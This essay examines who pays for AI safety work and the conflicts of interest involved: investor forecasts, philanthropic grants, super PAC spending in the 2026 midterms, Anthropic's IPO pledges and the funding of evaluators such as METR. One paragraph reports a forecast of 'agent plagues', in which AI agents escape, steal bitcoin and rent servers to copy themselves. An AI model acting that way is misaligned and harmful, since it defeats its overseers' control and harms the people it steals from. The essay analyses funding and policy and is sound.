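On the day in July when Aschenbrenner's fund sold most of its shares, many of them rose by 20 per cent or more. He had borrowed too much to wait, and he admitted to investors that being too early is the same as being wrong. That is true for an investor, but an early forecast about AI can still be correct. The July loss is therefore as poor a guide to the truth of his essay as the gains before it.

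The gains are some evidence that Aschenbrenner understood the demand for chips and power before most investors did, though a manager who borrows heavily in a rising market can also look skilled for a while. They are hardly any evidence for his warnings. Companies would buy the same chips and sign the same power contracts whether advanced AI was going to escape control or obey perfectly. If a profit is equally likely in both cases, the factor in the earlier calculation is one, and the profit shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

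Aschenbrenner's latest 167-page letter at least contains forecasts that people can check. He expects three years' worth of technical progress in 2027 alone, and expects Claude to automate 95 per cent of Anthropic's research by November of that year. In his fund's faster scenario, Anthropic's sales reach a yearly rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027. Analysts expect about $130 billion for the whole year, which is a different measure, but the gap is still very large. If the research forecast comes true, it will be much stronger evidence about self-improvement than any share price has been. The letter also warns of "agent plagues", AI agents that escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers on which to copy themselves. That warning could prove right even in a year when the fund loses money.

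### Was it reasonable to pay?

A donor can have good reason to fund work on a claim that later turns out false, or can be right by luck. Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to MIRI as a long shot, so the failure of MIRI's programme doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

The 2020 grant is harder to defend. In December 2019, MIRI had said publicly that it was disappointed with its concrete results so far, although it felt it was making steady progress. Open Philanthropy still raised its support steeply. It may have known more about the secret work than it could say, but on the public record it had a reason for doubt before it paid, and the verdict came within the year.

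The biology trial was worth funding whatever its result, even for people who didn't believe that chatbots would help beginners make a virus. It cost $1.9 million, and its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Tallinn could not fund a test like this in 2009, but his first cheque was small, and a modest chance that the argument was right was enough to justify paying someone to think about it. Justifying the much larger grants that followed also required evidence that the recipients could make progress.

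Karnofsky refused to fund the institute in 2012 partly because he expected advanced AI to be a tool rather than an agent. He was wrong about that, although most software engineers at the time would probably have agreed with him. He also doubted that the institute could produce a theory for making such machines safe, and its record so far is closer to his forecast than to its supporters' hopes. A donor who trusted Yudkowsky's view of the danger in 2012 would have had good reason to fund work on AI safety, but might have done better to fund someone other than the institute.

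## Who gains when the risk argument is believed?

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* sorted people who warn about AI into Baptists and bootleggers. The economist Bruce Yandle had coined the phrase to explain laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they sold more illegal drink when the shops were shut. Andreessen's bootleggers were mainly chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open models. He said anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

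This differs from the complaint that the funders had too little evidence. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether drink was harmful, and a warning about AI can be true even if it enriches the person who gives it. But someone who can't check a claim has to decide how far to trust the people making it, so their interests matter. The same applies to Andreessen. His venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, according to a student literature review by Adekoya (2025), and the firm would probably lose money if governments slowed AI down.

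### Would regulation help Anthropic?

Whether a safety law favours large labs depends on how legislators write it. Suppose that complying with one costs every company $10 million a year:

- A lab with sales of $50 billion pays 0.02 per cent of them.
- A start-up with sales of $20 million pays half of them.

A large lab might happily support this law, but a law that exempts companies with sales below $500 million costs a start-up nothing and protects the lab only from rivals that are already fairly large. Licences are more worrying, because a regulator can refuse one and would probably ask the existing labs what the conditions should be. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate a month before Andreessen's essay, so Andreessen was attacking a real proposal.

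In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that the company would prefer a single federal standard, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. The version of New York's bill that passed the legislature had a similar limit, covering only AI companies with revenue above $100 million, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*.

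Amodei answers the complaint about start-ups well, but is less convincing about large rivals. A law that makes every big lab publish safety procedures Anthropic already follows would burden Anthropic very little and its rivals rather more. Somebody who sincerely feared AI would also want the other labs to adopt those procedures, so Anthropic's support for such a law can't show whether fear or commercial advantage is the stronger motive. Anthropic's response to a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be more informative. One example might be a limit on using AI to do AI research, since Anthropic says its models already lead a quarter of that work.

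Sacks has since widened the accusation. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he described organisations tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. A White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them" and that it should explain them better. Better explanations may help with the criticism about shrimp, but they don't answer a charge about money and influence. Some of what Sacks describes is real. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz and Tuna try to shape the labs' work partly through grants for policy advocacy and lobbying. But people who believed that AI might kill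 everyone could be expected to try to influence the law.

### Fellows in Washington

In the autumn of 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had financed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows could shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also worried about licensing rules that would favour leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied using the fellowships to push a policy agenda.

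Outside organizations have paid for science fellows in Congress since the 1970s. The safety donors paid for one group of AI fellows, and that December Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia had supported another through a long-established scientific association.

A donor can influence policy without giving fellows instructions. If the people who choose the fellows all think extinction is the main danger, they may pick applicants who agree, and those applicants will give honest advice that happens to suit the donor. Publishing the donors' names helps an office allow for this. Congress could remove the problem by paying for enough technical staff of its own.

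### Two campaign funds

People who would lose from stricter rules also spend money on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In its announcement, Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who want a "clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" that creates jobs and protects users. In practice it wants light federal rules instead of a different law in each state. This is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would be a nuisance even for a careful company, but it would also suit investors who hope for weak federal rules.

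Public First, the main network on the other side, supports candidates who want to regulate AI. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started it, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Meta launched a third group, partly to resist regulation by the states.

The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

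| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

The side that wants more regulation therefore spent more, though it had raised less. The success rates are weak evidence of which side was more effective, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relays a report by WIRED. The money went mostly to primaries, where parties choose their candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that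 found only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. One early attack advert said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information found that this was wrong, though people associated with effective altruism had given him money. Bores lost his primary in June.

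This victory also lost his opponents future donations. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he would not donate again. Leading the Future couldn't rely on the politicians it helped, either. It spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation anyway. But most of its donors' aims require only that Congress doesn't pass a strict law, and blocking a law is easier than passing one because, as its spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

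The two networks' totals leave out much of what their donors spent. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns a frontier lab, spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as both networks together. Much of this money had little to do with AI, so it would be misleading to count it all toward one side of the argument.

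Sacks could fairly point out that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic. Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote the Californian law that Anthropic supported, win a seat in Congress. Its help included $3 million for a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Anthropic was therefore paying to elect someone who had written rules for AI labs. Still, Anthropic did not create the demand for those rules. In a Gallup poll that Gold cites, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

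### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Campaign money is at least openly partisan. Research groups and evaluators that are supposed to be independent of the labs are harder to judge if their donors' wealth consists of lab shares.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that this was already happening. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises his argument without verifying it. Bass said that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Berger said that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. Both may be right, since the couple use more than one non-profit, but they haven't named the one that holds the shares, so outsiders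 can't trace the money. METR says it refuses funding from AI labs, although the labs give it a lot of free use of their models for testing.

Even if Bass is right about the money, he still has to show that METR has been too kind to Anthropic. A second evaluator with different donors could test the same models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR's reports on Anthropic were consistently milder than the second evaluator's, but its reports on OpenAI were no milder, that would be good evidence of bias.

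Bass made a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the site's main funder. Readers of that article can at least take this into account.

Moskovitz's stake is much smaller than what Anthropic and its staff have since pledged. The table shows the value of each pledge at the listing price of $83 a share. The founders' figure comes from AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The others are based on TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, adjusted from a share price of about $95.

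| Pledge | Value | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---:|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company's shares | $71 billion | Anthropic |
| Seven founders, 80% of their equity | $112 billion | The founders |
| Employees' gifts | $20 billion | The employees |
| Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts | $46 billion | The employees, by what they give |
| **Total** | **$249 billion** | |

This is about a sixth of the company. Anthropic itself says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to public purposes.

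Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund. It might use the fund for gifts to charities, payments to particular groups of people or help for workers displaced by AI. The company has said that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Anthropic can continue supporting Public First with its other money.

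The fund also gains disproportionately when Anthropic's shares rise. Each time the company's value grows by 50 per cent, the board may add another 2 per cent of the shares. After the first such rise, the fund could own 7 per cent of a company worth 1.5 times as much:

(7% ÷ 5%) × 1.5 = 2.1

It would then more than double in value. A charity hoping for a grant from the fund would have a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

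The founders' pledge is the largest, but they can withdraw it. The employees' gifts are further along. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) says that about half the staff take part in the matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees give, so one who donates $1 million of shares can direct $4 million to a cause. For newer employees, it adds one share for every one they give.

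Staff and charities told TechCrunch that much of this money would probably go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. The journalist Shultz (2026) objects in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go. He admits that this is true of many rich donors, but few of them are choosing who will investigate their own employer.

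Donors like these could influence research without asking anyone for a favourable result or doing anything improper. Somebody who works at Anthropic probably believes that careful companies should build advanced AI, and is more likely to fund technical research that helps them do so than a campaign to shut them all down. If thousands of employees make this choice, groups that want to halt AI development could remain short of money while funding for the rest of the field grows.

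### When the share price falls

The safety budget would also rise and fall with the labs' share prices. Suppose donors have pledged $100 billion of lab shares and give away 10 per cent of the value each year:

- At today's price, they give $100 billion × 10% = $10 billion a year.
- If the price halves, they give $50 billion × 10% = $5 billion a year.

If a twentieth of this went to groups that examine the labs, their income would fall from $500 million to $250 million. They would have to lay off staff or find donors who didn't own the same shares.

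How much this matters depends on why the price fell. If AI had stopped improving, there might be less to worry about. If customers had moved to a rival lab, the danger might have moved there too, and the rival's staff might be less generous. The worst case would be a lab that was short of money and had started skipping safety tests, because its evaluators would lose funding just when they were most needed.

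An evaluator could even cause the fall. If it published a report that cut the price of the pledged shares by 10 per cent, its donors would have $1 billion less to give each year. The evaluator might publish the report without hesitating, but outsiders who saw only mild reports could not tell whether the labs were safe or the evaluators were worried about their funding. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes independent scrutiny of the labs as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

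Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares. If they sold half of the $100 billion at today's price and kept the cash, and the share price then halved, they would have $75 billion left ($50 billion in cash and $25 billion in shares) and could still give $7.5 billion. Selling everything would protect the whole budget, but most of Anthropic's staff can't do this before spring, and donors who expect the shares to keep rising will be reluctant to sell. Donors who have sold all their shares may still be loyal to the company that made them rich.

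Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he is right that most of its money so far came from Facebook. But Coefficient is looking for new donors and is popular with Anthropic's executives. Berger also said of the labs, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Philanthropy avoids self-regulation only if the people who pay for scrutiny have different interests from the labs.

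### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient has adopted a more unusual safeguard. On 22 October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets, all their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Manifund, Coefficient wants to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. According to AMF, Coefficient expects to make several hundred million dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

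The policy removes an obvious conflict of interest. If Coefficient backs a company that tests AI models and then pays for research recommending compulsory tests, it will not profit when a law requiring them passes. AMF will, but it has no part in writing AI policy.

However, AMF is also one of Coefficient's largest grantees. In August, Coefficient provided $212 million of a $276 million grant to AMF (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Suppose Coefficient plans to give AMF another $200 million, and AMF then sells the donated shares for $150 million. If Coefficient decides that AMF now needs only $50 million more, it has $150 million to spend on other things, just as if it had kept the shares. This could happen without any bad intention, because sensible donors consider how much money a charity already has. Coefficient could avoid this by fixing its grants to AMF before anyone knew what the shares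 were worth, and publishing the amounts.

The policy also leaves older interests in place. It covers companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, but outsiders can't learn from it who controls the couple's Anthropic shares. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved those shares to a non-profit partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", but they didn't name the non-profit, and naming it would help dispel that perception. Any Meta shares left from Moskovitz's years at Facebook would also give them an interest in a large AI developer. And Coefficient will naturally hope for the success of companies it has chosen, even when it can't profit from them.

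### Refusing lab money

The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It says no single donor dominates. If a research group that Astralis supports criticises Anthropic, no Anthropic employee can punish the group by giving less to Astralis.

The rule as Manifund reports it doesn't mention investors, so a venture capitalist with a billion dollars of Anthropic shares could apparently donate even though a junior engineer at the company could not. Extending the rule to anyone with a large holding of lab shares would close this gap, but it would exclude many of the rich people who care about AI. Astralis also runs one programme with Macroscopic, which invests for profit in the areas where it makes grants.

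Refusing money also limits how much a funder can give. Astralis hoped to reach around $100 million in 2026. If Anthropic's employees gave away a tenth of their $66 billion in pledges and matching each year, and a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $330 million a year. A few funders who refuse such money can support some independent critics, but most researchers would still depend on funders who accept it.

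METR has a rule against taking money from labs, but an evaluator still needs a lab's permission to test its models, and the lab can withdraw that permission no matter who pays the evaluator's salaries.

### Government money

A government could pay for scrutiny out of taxes, which come from the whole economy and would fall much less than a lab's shares in a crash. It could also require labs by law to admit evaluators, which no donor can do. Government funding could therefore remove a dependence that the other two safeguards leave in place.

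Governments have not yet provided much of this independence. Labs help to pay for Britain's Alignment Project, for instance. Berger says government institutes have had trouble keeping their staff, whom labs can easily pay more. Governments also have their own interests. A government that wants its country to win an AI race, or hopes to use the models in its armed forces, may not welcome a report that would delay them.

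A compulsory levy would be one way to use the labs' money while reducing their influence. The American drug regulator collects fees from the companies whose products it reviews, but the companies can't choose the reviewers. An AI regulator could likewise choose the evaluators itself and charge each lab according to the computing power it uses for training, so that the regulator's budget didn't depend on share prices. Labs then couldn't reward evaluators for being lenient or drop them for being harsh. They could still press the regulator for leniency and spend money to elect the politicians who set the levy.
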